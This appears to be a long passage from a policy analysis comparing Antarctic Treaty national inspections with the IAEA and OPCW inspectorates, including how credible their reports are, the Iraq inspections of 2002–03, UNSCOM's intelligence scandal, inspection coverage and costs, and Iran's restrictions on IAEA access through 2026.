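Kydd uses the model to explain why Argentina's military rulers dismissed a warning in 1982 that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning came from the United States, which sympathized with Britain. By contrast, the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic accepted NATO's terms in 1999 after Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, warned him to take a ground invasion seriously. The same reasoning suggests that an accused government, or its allies, will take a finding most seriously when it comes from a friend.

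An inspectorate that is neutral between two states could still favor peace over war, and so have the peacemaker's problem too. Suppose its leaders fear that an accusation will start a war, so they hold back half of their accusations, true and false alike. The rates in the table fall to 35% and 1%. The ratio for an accusation is still 35, but a clean report now lowers a 10% chance of a violation only to about 6.8%.

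This comparison has limits. Unlike Kydd's mediators, who can offer only words, inspectors can offer measurements, and a government that can examine them has less need to ask about the inspectors' motives. The worked example also follows Calvert in treating each inspector's error rates as fixed, but in practice inspectors may change what they report depending on who else is reporting. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) find in *The Choice of Political Advisors* that a leader sometimes does better to drop a like-minded adviser, because doing so keeps a better-informed but more biased one truthful. Sending both a rival and an inspectorate could likewise make one of them less candid, although nobody appears to have tested this on real inspections.

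### Giving intelligence to inspectors

A state with secret evidence of a violation can publish it, keep it secret or give it to an inspectorate. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) considers sharing between intelligence agencies and inspectorates critical to effective verification, despite the risks to both, because the agencies are often the first to detect secret work and the inspectorates can go and check.

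Publishing evidence can expose its source, and fear of this also discourages challenge inspections. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that the same fear often keeps governments silent about violations they would like to expose. Governments can instead give the evidence to an international body that can keep secrets and act on the evidence without circulating it. Carnegie and Carson find that states shared more intelligence with the IAEA after it improved its protection of secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The fall may have other causes too, such as the wider access the IAEA gained from the 1990s onward. Their later book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, extends the argument to sensitive commercial information.

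Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that the arrangement gives the states with the best intelligence some influence over where inspectors look. A rival's accusation still deserves a ratio of 3 if the inspectorate merely repeats it. It earns a higher one only if the inspectors have tested it, and confidentiality may prevent outsiders from finding out whether they did.

Russia and Iran have both used the IAEA's reliance on outside intelligence against it. In 2011 the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, drew partly on intelligence from member states when he suggested that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. Russia objected, and its diplomats began using the phrase "intelligence-driven", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a Washington think tank. Russia in Global Affairs describes a later dispute in which Iran refused IAEA requests, saying they relied on "fabricated information" from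 intelligence services. A guilty state would say this whatever the evidence, but an innocent one might say it too. Some of the intelligence that inspectors received in 2003 was in fact fabricated.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council barred Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range over 150 kilometers. Inspectors left the country in late 1998 and returned on November 27, 2002. The IAEA looked for nuclear work. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, covered the other banned weapons.

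On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the Security Council. ReliefWeb's *Powell presents US case to Security Council of Iraq's failure to disarm* quotes his assurance that he was offering "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". He described hidden weapons, mobile laboratories for making biological agents, and aluminum tubes for uranium centrifuges. A week earlier, President George W. Bush had cited a British report that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

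On March 7, the inspectors gave their last reports before the war. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, published its findings.

| American claim | Inspectors by March 7, 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminum tubes were for centrifuges | IAEA: probably not, with all the evidence pointing to rockets | Most likely for rockets |
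| Iraq had sought uranium in Africa | IAEA: documents on a sale by Niger were not authentic | No evidence that Iraq sought uranium abroad after 1991 |
| Trucks carried biological weapons laboratories | UNMOVIC: no evidence so far | No evidence of them, and suspicious trailers were for making hydrogen |
| Iraq had hidden chemical and biological weapons | UNMOVIC: a few empty chemical munitions, with many old weapons still unaccounted for | Iraq had destroyed its hidden stocks in 1991 and 1992, apart from scattered old munitions |

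The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* explains how the agency tested nuclear claims about Iraq. American officials had argued that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for centrifuges because their tolerances were too fine for ordinary rockets. The agency consulted centrifuge manufacturing experts and obtained Iraq's design drawings, purchase records and committee minutes. It found that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, then changed them repeatedly as committees tried to rescue a failing rocket programme.

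Several states had given the IAEA documents on an alleged uranium sale by Niger. The agency compared their format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded, with the agreement of outside experts, that the documents were not authentic. Some errors were crude. According to CNN (2003), one letter dated October 2000 bore the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years. A British inquiry in 2004 still considered the wider claim about Africa well founded because that claim relied on other intelligence, but the Iraq Survey Group found nothing to support it.

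UNMOVIC was more cautious than the IAEA. By mid-February it had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, according to ReliefWeb's *No illicit weapons found so far*. But in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, Blix (2003) listed unanswered questions about anthrax, the nerve agent VX and aerial bombs. The inspectors had asked 38 Iraqis for private interviews, and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Blix wanted better information about where to look more than he wanted extra staff, and he estimated that the main remaining tasks would take months.

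UNMOVIC's report that it had found no evidence of mobile laboratories in Iraq was more believable because the inspectors had shown they were willing to rule against Iraq on missiles. An expert panel calculated that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than allowed, and UNMOVIC required Iraq to destroy the missiles even though Iraq disputed the result. By March 7, Iraq had destroyed 34 of them.

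This result favors the inspectorates, but it compares them with intelligence agencies, not with national observers. The American claims came from intercepted calls, satellite images and informants, and American observers with UNMOVIC's access might have reached UNMOVIC's conclusions. The Iraq Survey Group, whose staff came from the United States, Britain and Australia, did reach them. All three governments had gone to war over the alleged weapons and had much to gain from finding them. The group's failure to find them was the kind of clean report that, by Calvert's argument, should be persuasive, and it convinced many people whom the UN inspectors had not. However, the group had free access to an occupied country, which no arms control treaty will offer.

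### Correct, believed and heeded

The record of the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003) shows that members drew different conclusions from the same two briefings on March 7. France's foreign minister concluded that the IAEA would soon be able to certify the end of Iraq's nuclear program. Pakistan cited the agency's finding and saw no imminent threat. Spain's foreign minister considered the threat unchanged since 1991. Iraq's ambassador claimed that the inspectors had proved there were no banned weapons. He turned out to be right that there were none, but the inspectors had said only that they had found no evidence of them.

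Powell questioned the IAEA's ability to detect a violation. He told the council that in 1991 the agency had been days away from wrongly deciding that Iraq had no nuclear program. A reader who began 90% sure that Iraq was guilty, and used the detection rate in the worked example, would still have been 73% sure after a clean report. A reader who thought inspectors would find only 20% of violations would have been 88% sure. But the failure of 1991 was a poor guide to 2003. Before the Gulf War, the IAEA had visited only sites that Iraq declared. In 2003 the inspectors could go anywhere without notice, and the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites in a little over three months.

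Powell could have accepted every finding about weapons and kept his main argument, which was about Iraq's intentions. He asked whether Iraq's leaders had decided to disarm and cooperate fully, and said that the number of inspectors could not answer this. In *Powell's U.N. Speech*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Phillips (2003) likewise argued that Powell had to prove only that Iraq was not cooperating, not that it had banned weapons. On the day of the February speech, Cirincione (2003) observed in *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat* that most other governments were asking how dangerous Iraq was. The Iraq Survey Group later gave Powell's view of Iraqi intentions some support, concluding that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to make banned weapons again once sanctions ended.

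The United States, Britain and Spain failed to win enough support for a resolution clearing the way for war and dropped it without a vote. The inspectors' reports may have helped the resolution's opponents, but France, Germany and Russia had already called for longer inspections in February, so its failure does not show how many minds the reports changed. The inspectors left Iraq on March 18. Blix presented UNMOVIC's plan for its remaining work the next day, as his *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003) record, and the war began that same day.

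The inspectors were right about Iraq's weapons, and many governments believed them, but the governments with the most influence on the outcome went to war anyway. Better inspectors could have changed this only if those governments' decision depended on how likely Iraq was to have weapons. If a government would go to war over a 5% chance, a report that lowers its estimate from 60% to 20% will not stop it.

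Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, recounts that the IAEA's findings against Iran in the 2000s led to Security Council sanctions and then to the 2015 nuclear deal. Syria lost some of its rights in the OPCW, but Russia, which supported Syria and has a veto, blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. Both organizations had reported violations, and the outcomes differed because of what the council's permanent members were willing to do about them.

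### What the Antarctic reports can show

Published inspection reports from Antarctica rarely allege a military violation. CSIS cites the treaty secretariat's count of 60 inspections by early 2024, many of them at the stations of friendly states. This record is good evidence against the fear that national observers will routinely invent and publish violations. If rivals did so in 30% of innocent cases, as in the worked example, the chance of ten clean reports in a row on innocent stations would be about 3%.

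The record is much weaker evidence of whether observers would find or reveal a real violation, because nobody has a list of confirmed military violations to compare with the reports. Observers may have reported no violations because there were none, because they missed them, or because their governments kept them quiet. The last explanation is plausible. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue from nuclear cases that publicizing violations can weaken rules by revealing how often states break them and by making the violations look more threatening. Governments that want to preserve the rules therefore choose carefully which violations to expose. American officials were similarly concerned about harmony when they sent their first team of observers to Antarctica in 1964.

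Suppose that governments published only one in ten of their observers' accusations. The published accusation rates would be 9% for guilty stations and 3% for innocent ones. There would be about a 74% chance that ten reports in a row on innocent stations were all clean, so the actual record would look quite normal. But each clean report would lower a 10% suspicion of guilt only to about 9.4%, compared with 1.6% if governments published everything. Outsiders cannot tell from the published reports alone which situation they are in.

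Courtesy does not always stop observers from publishing other kinds of criticism. In 2020, for example, the United States complained that China's environmental evaluation was overdue. But a government risks much less by complaining about late paperwork than by accusing a rival of hiding weapons.

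## Who can inspect often enough and well enough

In most years, no government sends inspectors to most Antarctic stations, so there are no inspection reports on them. An inspection takes money, transport and specialists' time. Under the Antarctic Treaty, each government that inspects must provide these itself, while the IAEA and the OPCW fund their inspections from common budgets.

### Counting Antarctic inspections

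The usual total for Antarctic Treaty inspections is 60 since 1961, the last of which ended in February 2020. The Argentine diplomat Conde Garrido took this figure from the treaty secretariat's database for *Participación argentina en inspecciones antárticas* (2023). The total is now at least 62, because Australian observers inspected French sites in December 2023, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Treaty inspections*, and American officials visited the Larsemann Hills in January 2026.

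Each of these inspections is an expedition that may visit one station or twenty. Conde Garrido counts 335 station visits on the first 60 expeditions. The 44 that a country made alone averaged 4.7 stations each, and the 16 joint ones, which let governments share the cost, averaged 8.1.

Published totals for American inspections conflict. In a 2024 CSIS paper, Muntean counted 17, but later called the January 2026 inspection the 16th. The lower figure has better support. The American announcement carried by HSToday in 2020 called that year's inspection the 15th, and CARI, a foreign policy council in Buenos Aires, cites a 2025 work by Muntean for 15 American inspections out of 60, which would make the 2026 inspection the 16th. The 17 may come from a looser definition, since the 2024 paper counts two American inspections since 2013 but only one "full" inspection in the past decade. Australia's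 totals are also inconsistent. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts treaty inspection of Antarctic stations* called the 2020 expedition the country's tenth. The division now counts twelve but lists only one since then.

Between the first inspection in 1963 and February 2020, observers made about six station visits a year. At that rate, each of the roughly 80 stations CSIS counts would be visited about once every 14 years on average. In the nearly seven years since then, the two known expeditions have reached about six stations, or fewer than one a year. At that pace, visiting every station once would take about 90 years. The pandemic explains part of the slowdown, but not why so few governments have resumed inspections.

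### Who inspects, and where

By Conde Garrido's count, the United States took part in 100 of the 335 station visits, Britain in 93 and Australia in 46. These add up to 71% of the total, but joint visits are counted once for each country involved. Britain and Australia visited 20 stations together in 2005. Counting those visits only once lowers the three countries' share to about 65%, and doing the same for a joint American, British and New Zealand expedition would lower it a little more.

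Twenty-three of the Antarctic Treaty's 29 consultative parties have inspected at least once. Bulgaria, Ecuador, India, Poland, Ukraine and Uruguay have not. According to CSIS, 12 countries carried out inspections in the treaty's first three decades and 22 did in the next three. But many of the newcomers inspected only once. The 2017 tables by the Netherlands, Republic of Korea and United States list 20 countries that had inspected since 1998, 12 of them only once.

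Inspectors also tend to go where travel is easy. Six stations in the South Shetland Islands, near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula, received 72 visits, more than a fifth of the total. Russia's Bellingshausen station alone had 15. Three of Argentina's 13 stations had never had a visit.

CSIS finds that the seven states that claim territory in Antarctica mostly inspect the areas they claim, probably because they know the region, have transport there and want to learn what others are doing in it. Only two of Britain's eight inspections went outside its claim, and none of Argentina's or Chile's did. Australia is the main exception, having visited the Ross Sea and the Antarctic Peninsula.

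This habit leaves the claimants' own stations poorly covered. Nearly all of these stations are on land their operators claim, where a claimant inspects other countries' stations but relies on outsiders to inspect its own. France's Dumont d'Urville station went uninspected from 1995 until Australia inspected it in 2023. No country claims Marie Byrd Land, in West Antarctica, so no claimant routinely inspects there. CSIS reported in 2025 that China planned to open a station there in 2027, about 11 miles from Russkaya, a closed Russian station that Moscow intends to reopen with a new runway for long-haul aircraft.

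Russkaya was one of 40 facilities on the 2017 list of places with no recorded inspection since 1998. For 34 of them the list showed no inspection at any date. Some were disused, and the United States asked for the list to show which were still in use. Five operated all year:

| Station | Country | Last inspection on the 2017 list | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrano II | Argentina | 1982 | None in Argentina's records to 2021 |
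| Dumont d'Urville | France | 1994 | Australia, 2023 |
| Mirny | Russia | 1994 | None by Australia or the United States |
| Orcadas | Argentina | 1994 | None in Argentina's records to 2021 |
| Progress | Russia | Never | United States, 2026 |

In 2012 American and Russian officials jointly inspected the Indian and Chinese stations in the Larsemann Hills, but not Progress, the Russian station there. A joint team adds less inspection capacity than its size suggests if it skips its members' own sites.

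### Comparing the three regimes

These numbers are very small compared with the more than 3,000 field activities that the IAEA carried out in 2024. The OPCW made 241 inspections of industrial sites in 2019, the last full year before the pandemic, when almost 5,000 sites were open to inspection. The staff and budget figures below are approximate and describe the mid-2020s.

| | Antarctic Treaty | IAEA safeguards | OPCW |
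|---|---|---|---|
| Places to inspect | About 80 stations | Over 1,300 | Almost 5,000 industrial sites |
| Visits a year | About 6 until 2020, under 1 since | More than 3,000 | 241 |
| Average gap between visits | 14 years until 2020 | 5 months | 20 years |
| Permanent staff | No inspectors | About 300 inspectors, with several hundred other safeguards staff | About 500 in the whole organization |
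| Yearly budget | None of its own | €160 million, plus voluntary contributions | €80 million for the whole organization |

A standing inspectorate does not guarantee frequent visits. The OPCW has a permanent staff and Antarctica has none, yet an average chemical site waited longer for a visit than an average Antarctic station did before 2020. But the OPCW selects sites at random, so a plant's managers cannot rule out an inspection in any year, whereas the staff of an Antarctic station far from any airfield can be fairly sure that no inspectors will come.

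Inspection effort also varies widely around the average within each regime. The OPCW visits sites that handle the most dangerous chemicals far more often than ordinary plants, and the IAEA spends much more time at an enrichment plant than at a small research reactor.

An Antarctic expedition and an IAEA field activity are also different units. In December 2023 three Australians spent four days inspecting one year-round station, one seasonal facility and a supply ship, and the Australian Antarctic Division's *Report of Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2023* runs to more than 50 pages. The 2005 expedition led by Britain covered 26 sites, but each expedition counts as one inspection. An IAEA field activity may be a long inventory check at a fuel plant or a short visit to confirm that a seal is intact. Antarctic observers may look at anything from weapons to sewage, while IAEA inspectors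 usually have a narrow question and years of records to answer it with.

Time in the field is a fairer measure. If six observers had spent a full day on each of the 335 Antarctic station visits, which is probably an overestimate, the total would be about 2,000 working days in nearly six decades. IAEA inspectors spend about 14,000 days in the field every year, including travel, so they would match that total in about two months.

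Costs are harder to compare. The IAEA's safeguards budget comes to a little over €50,000 per field activity, but it also pays for laboratories, cameras and analysts in Vienna. Antarctic inspectors mostly travel on ships and planes that their governments already use for science. For its 2020 expedition, Australia used a military transport jet, two types of smaller aircraft and its own ice runway. A government that had to hire all this for one inspection would probably not carry it out. In the 2017 report, France cited both the cost and the lack of ships and aircraft as obstacles, and said that experts may struggle to find the time.

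National inspections depend on science programs, so decisions unrelated to verification can also affect them. For 2026, the Trump administration first asked Congress for $500 million for polar research and operations. Congress provided $700 million, according to Muntean, including at least $118 million for Antarctic logistics. If Congress had accepted the proposed cut, the United States might have lost some of its ability to inspect.

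### How many pairs of states

If each of *n* states inspected every other, the number of pairings of inspector and inspected state would be:

*Pairings = n × (n − 1)*

With two states, there are 2 possible pairings of an inspecting state and an inspected state. With 29 there are 812, and with 40 there are 1,560. At six station visits a year, the 29 consultative parties would need about 135 years to cover every pairing once. Argentina has received more inspections than any other country, but by 2021 only 16 of the other 28 consultative parties had sent observers there, and ten of those parties had done so only as members of joint teams.

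However, nobody needs all 812 visits, because one published report can serve every reader. If everyone trusts the observers, one visit to each of the 29 states is enough, which is the same number an inspectorate would need. Most treaties would need a number between 29 and 812, since governments believe some inspectors more than others. Suppose the 29 states form three groups, and each group believes only reports by its own members. Each state then needs three visits, one by each group, for a total of 87. That is three times as many as a trusted inspectorate would make, but far fewer than 812.

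Sharing reports creates a different problem because each government can wait for another to pay. Suppose an expedition costs $5 million and its report is worth $1 million to each of the 29 parties. The report is worth $29 million in total, but no party would gain by paying for the expedition alone. An inspectorate could charge each party about $172,000, which would leave all of them better off.

The Antarctic record fits this account, in that three countries do most of the inspecting and six do none. The three also benefit from inspecting in ways that countries reading their reports do not. American officials went to the Ross Sea in 2020 partly to look at a runway they might use themselves, and a claimant learns who is doing what on land it considers its own. Conde Garrido also lists prestige within the treaty system and a chance to study other countries' technology. These private benefits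 make national inspection possible, but they also steer it toward places that interest the inspectors. An inspection of Russia's Mirny station might matter more to the treaty than another visit to the South Shetlands but be of less interest to the countries that have the ships to carry it out.

### What a day at a station can establish

Most Antarctic inspection visits last less than a day. Rodolfo Sánchez and Birgit Njåstad, specialists in Antarctic environmental management quoted by Conde Garrido, conclude that such short visits can give only a superficial picture. They think inspections have helped enforce minimum environmental standards, but that inspectors have to return to the same station to see whether anything has improved.

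Argentina and France fill in the official checklist for their own stations in advance, so that observers can spend a short visit looking around. Norway warned in the 2017 report against relying on these completed checklists, because what inspectors find on site is more interesting than what the host wrote down.

The advance notices that observers study before they leave are often missing. CSIS found in 2024 that only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had filed their annual report in each of the past ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Hardly any country reported on military personnel and equipment, although the treaty requires it. In May 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the parties adopted a resolution urging one another to use the reporting system more. An observer learns little from finding an undeclared antenna at a station that declares almost nothing,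 whereas a state must explain an undeclared cylinder of uranium that an IAEA inspector finds.

Satellite ground stations are the hardest to inspect. A satellite in a polar orbit circles the Earth about 14 times a day and passes near both poles each time. An antenna in Antarctica can contact it on most of its orbits, while one near the equator gets only a few chances a day. Frequent contact is as useful for receiving images from a spy satellite as it is for receiving weather data. The table compares what observers could learn in a day with what they could learn from instruments left behind.

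| Question | One-day visit | Instruments left in place |
|---|---|---|
| How many antennas are there, and how large? | Yes | Yes, including any that arrive later |
| Which satellites do they follow? | Those followed that day, and others only if the station's logs are honest | Yes, if a sealed sensor records where each antenna points |
| Does the station listen to other countries' signals? | Seldom, because a receiver gives off almost nothing to detect | Sometimes, if inspectors can also examine the software and recordings |
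| Who uses the data at home? | No | No |

Suppose a station misuses an antenna on one day in ten. A surprise visit has a 10% chance of falling on such a day. With a day and a half of notice, which the Americans gave in 2020, the station can stop the misuse until the observers leave. A sensor that runs for 30 days has about a 96% chance of recording at least one day of misuse (1 − 0.9^30), provided the station cannot tamper with the sensor or change its own behavior while the sensor is there. The Antarctic Treaty gives observers access to every station but has no provision for leaving equipment behind, so the parties would have to agree on that separately.

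Instruments work so well for the IAEA because what it looks for leaves lasting evidence. If someone removes uranium, the inventory stays short, and particles of uranium can stay on a wall for years. Listening to a satellite leaves no such evidence, so copying the IAEA's cameras would help with the second row of the table much more than with the last.

The composition of the teams makes the problem worse. The governments that answered the 2017 questions wanted inspectors who knew about law, ecology, fuel tanks, first aid and historic huts, among other things, but none mentioned satellite communications or military electronics. The American team in 2020 did include national security officials, and a state that suspects a particular antenna can send an engineer who builds similar ones. But most recent inspections have concentrated on the environment, and when environmental specialists report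 "no military equipment", their report is weak evidence that an antenna has no military use.

CSIS recommends that the United States review the information it already has on telescopes, communications equipment and satellite navigation stations. If that is not enough, Washington could propose that states declare more about such equipment, and inspectors could check the declarations at the most important sites. This would produce a reliable inventory, which CSIS calls the first step in judging the risks. The inventory would have to include American GPS equipment as well as China's BeiDou receivers, so any government that wanted it would have to accept questions about its own equipment.

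The inspection flights that Press and McGee propose would also help, because they could reach remote stations and would suit countries without large fleets. Australia flew over Russia's Molodezhnaya station in 2010. In 2020 its observers made the first ground visit since 1983, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020*. A flight can reveal a new runway or antenna and help a government decide where to send people, but aircraft, like satellites, have difficulty detecting anything under a roof.

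### What limits an inspectorate

The IAEA and the OPCW have more people and better instruments than any Antarctic expedition, but their members set their budgets. For long periods, IAEA members have allowed the regular budget to rise only with inflation, while states have built new reactors and fuel plants. If the workload grows by 3% a year and the budget stays flat in real terms, the agency will have about 26% less to spend on each unit of work after ten years. It can make up some of the difference with cameras that send their data to Vienna, or by visiting low-risk facilities less often.

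Inspectorates can also be given new tasks suddenly. In 2015 the IAEA estimated that monitoring the nuclear deal with Iran would cost €9.2 million a year, about 6% of its present safeguards budget. It relied at first on voluntary contributions for much of this. A staff of 300 can't take on many such tasks without neglecting other work.

Inspections can quickly become less frequent when money runs short. In November 2026, the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget. If industrial inspections fell by the same proportion from their 2019 level, there would be about 180 a year, and the average gap between visits to a site would rise from 20 years to 27. National inspectors can run short of money too, but if the United States cancels an expedition, Australia can still go, whereas a shortfall at an international inspectorate affects every country it covers.

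The largest gap in an inspectorate's coverage is undeclared sites, and it has little to do with money. Most of the IAEA's 3,000 field activities take place where states have declared nuclear material. Visits under the Additional Protocol, which can go beyond the usual inspection points, make up well under a tenth of them. Doubling the number of inspectors could raise the average from 2.3 visits a year per declared facility to 4.6, but might hardly change the chance of finding a secret plant elsewhere. To find one, the agency needs satellite images, trade records, intelligence from governments and the right to visit the places these point to.

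Antarctic observers can already inspect any building on the continent without showing that it is suspicious, and a new base would be hard to hide from satellites and supply ships. But the observers lack the means to inspect often. The IAEA can afford thousands of visits a year but needs legal grounds to inspect anywhere other than declared sites. Antarctic inspection would therefore gain more from extra money than from wider access, while the opposite is true of the IAEA.

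## How politics enters each arrangement

Governments control inspectors' funding and access, and some use that power for purposes that have little to do with verification. They can also put their own agents on a team or attack a finding they dislike. Most well-documented cases come from international inspectorates, but national observers may face at least as much interference. Inspectorates have written rules on staff, access and evidence, so people notice when a government breaks or exploits them.

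### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had only weeks to find people who could recognize a nerve agent plant or a missile engine. Nearly all such people worked for governments, so governments lent them to UNSCOM and usually kept paying their salaries. The United States also lent a U-2 spy plane, and several countries shared intelligence.

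The loans helped UNSCOM find weapons. Its teams oversaw the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and uncovered a biological weapons program that Iraq had denied for four years. With some help from Israeli intelligence, inspectors traced imports of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, in quantities far beyond what Iraq's hospitals needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents.

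An inspector on loan from a government works for both that government and the inspectorate. In the mid-1990s, UNSCOM began intercepting the radio messages of Iraqi security units to learn how they moved papers and equipment before inspections. It relied on foreign intelligence services for the equipment and much of the analysis. According to a Washington Post investigation of March 1999, American intelligence then hid its own devices in the network that carried pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras, and listened to the Iraqi military for about three years without telling UNSCOM's leaders.

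Iraq had long complained of spying, and in November 1997 it expelled the American inspectors. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Some of the targets belonged to the security organizations that UNSCOM had been studying. Critics, including the former inspector Scott Ritter, charged that information from the commission had helped to select them. Iraq's complaint about spying was partly true, even though it also served Iraq's interest in getting rid of the inspectors.

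UNSCOM's findings about weapons rested on documents, samples and munitions that others could examine, so the scandal did not make them false. But it made the commission very hard to defend in the Security Council, and its inspectors never returned to Iraq.

In December 1999 the council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, the commission that Hans Blix led in 2002 and 2003. UNMOVIC's staff had to be UN employees, bound by the UN Charter's ban on taking instructions from governments, and the UN paid them out of Iraq's oil sales. Blix also insisted that governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but could not expect any in return.

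The new rules removed the most obvious conflict of interest, because inspectors were no longer on defense ministries' payrolls. Iraq still kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years and let it in only when the United States was threatening to invade. In January 2003 Saddam Hussein again accused inspectors of doing intelligence work. A staff contract can't stop an inspector from secretly passing information to a government, but it makes doing so a breach of the organization's rules. Many of UNSCOM's experts, by contrast, were still employed by their governments.

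UNMOVIC's independence weakened its supply of intelligence. Governments had less control over a secret once they had shared it with a staff drawn from dozens of countries, and they received nothing in return. In December 2002 Blix complained publicly that Washington and London were not telling his inspectors enough about where to look. More tips came in January, but Blix later said that they had led to finds at only three sites, and that none of the finds involved weapons of mass destruction.

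The loss mattered less in 2003 than it seemed to at the time, but only because Iraq had almost nothing left to find. If a country is hiding a program, one good tip may be decisive, as the one about growth medium was in 1995. UNMOVIC did regain one benefit of the old system in February 2003, when an American U-2 began flying over Iraq on its behalf. This suggests that an inspectorate can borrow equipment without also borrowing analysts, although the United States still saw the photographs.

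### Iran and the right to refuse

An inspected state can also shape a team by refusing the inspectors it fears most. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. They included some of the agency's leading experts on uranium enrichment and, according to its director general, Rafael Grossi, made up about a third of its core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran. Grossi conceded that the safeguards agreement formally allowed the withdrawal but condemned the way Iran had used this right. Iran replied that more than a hundred other inspectors could still come. It blamed the United States, Britain, France and Germany, accusing them of misusing the Board of Governors for political ends. The inspectors thus lost their access because of a dispute among governments, without anyone having to show that they had done anything wrong.

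The quarrel centered on technical findings. In June 2025, Grossi reported in the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three sites Iran had never declared, after visits in 2019 and 2020. Iran had either not answered the agency's questions or given answers that were not technically credible, and it had tried to clean up the sites. The agency concluded that the sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s, but it could not tell whether the program's material was still outside safeguards. Iran had also stopped applying a rule that requires a state to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one.

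On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Iranian officials accused Grossi of bias and said the agency's report had given the attackers a pretext. They also objected that the agency would not condemn the attacks.

The timing isn't good evidence of bias, though it makes the charge understandable. Israel must have planned such a large campaign long before the vote, and Iran had known about the uranium particles for years. Iran has a stronger argument about where the agency's leads came from. Israel's prime minister had publicly named one of the three sites, Turquzabad, in 2018, so inspectors were following up an enemy's accusation. But they tested it by taking samples, and laboratory results do not depend on who suggested the visit.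 A few days into the war, Grossi said publicly that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. His statement did not help the attackers' case, and Iran's foreign ministry complained that it came too late.

After the bombing, Iran passed a law requiring its Supreme National Security Council to approve inspections. Visits that the safeguards agreement had made routine now needed a political decision each time. Inspectors have had only partial access since then.

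| When | What happened | What inspectors could visit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Iran refused several experienced inspectors | Declared nuclear sites, with fewer enrichment specialists |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | Nothing, once the last inspectors had left in early July |
| September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo | Many of the undamaged sites, with advance notice |
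| February 2026 | The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again | Nothing |
| June 2026 | The IAEA resumed a little work | The Bushehr power plant |

The Cairo agreement gave inspectors a way to return to Iran. By November 2025, however, they had not visited any of the bombed sites, according to the IAEA (2025), and Iran had not sent the report it owed on the material there. When the Board passed a resolution that month demanding the missing information, Iran declared the agreement void. In February 2026 the agency stopped all its field work in Iran because of the fighting. The IAEA (2026) told the Board in June that it had just made a routine inspection at Bushehr but could not carry out its duties anywhere else in the country.

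The IAEA's greatest concern is 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which no inspector has checked since June 2025. At that level it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the agency counts as a significant quantity for highly enriched uranium. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes that inspectors would normally check such material every month. By November 2026 they had missed about 17 checks. Each missed check makes the next one harder to interpret. If Iran eventually presents 400 kilograms, inspectors can weigh it, but they will struggle to tell whether the rest is under rubble or in a secret store.

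Iran may also have an enrichment plant that no inspector has ever entered. In June 2025 it told the IAEA about a plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The Associated Press reports that Bushehr is the only site inspected since that June, but the IAEA's statements record visits to others in the autumn of 2025.

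Neither side had changed its position when the Board met in November 2026. The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors away, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Grossi had told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran says it will resume full cooperation once legal and practical conditions allow. Its envoy, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption confuses the victim with the aggressor, the state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). In September Iran had called it "irrational" to expect normal inspections under attack, according to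 Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026).

Iran also told the Board's members that the United States, which sits on the Board, would learn what inspectors found, with no guarantee that it would not use the information to choose targets. Iran pointed to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. This objection is hard to dismiss for the missing uranium and the Isfahan plant, since secrecy about their location may be all that protects them. It is weaker for the plants already bombed, whose locations are known, although a report on the damage could help an attacker decide whether to strike again.

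The IAEA has asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures", which could begin with the places where inspectors would reveal least. But an inspectorate that reports to all its members cannot withhold its reports from one of them, and one member was at war with Iran. National observers from a country on good terms with Iran would avoid this problem because they would report only to their own government, but Washington might not believe them.

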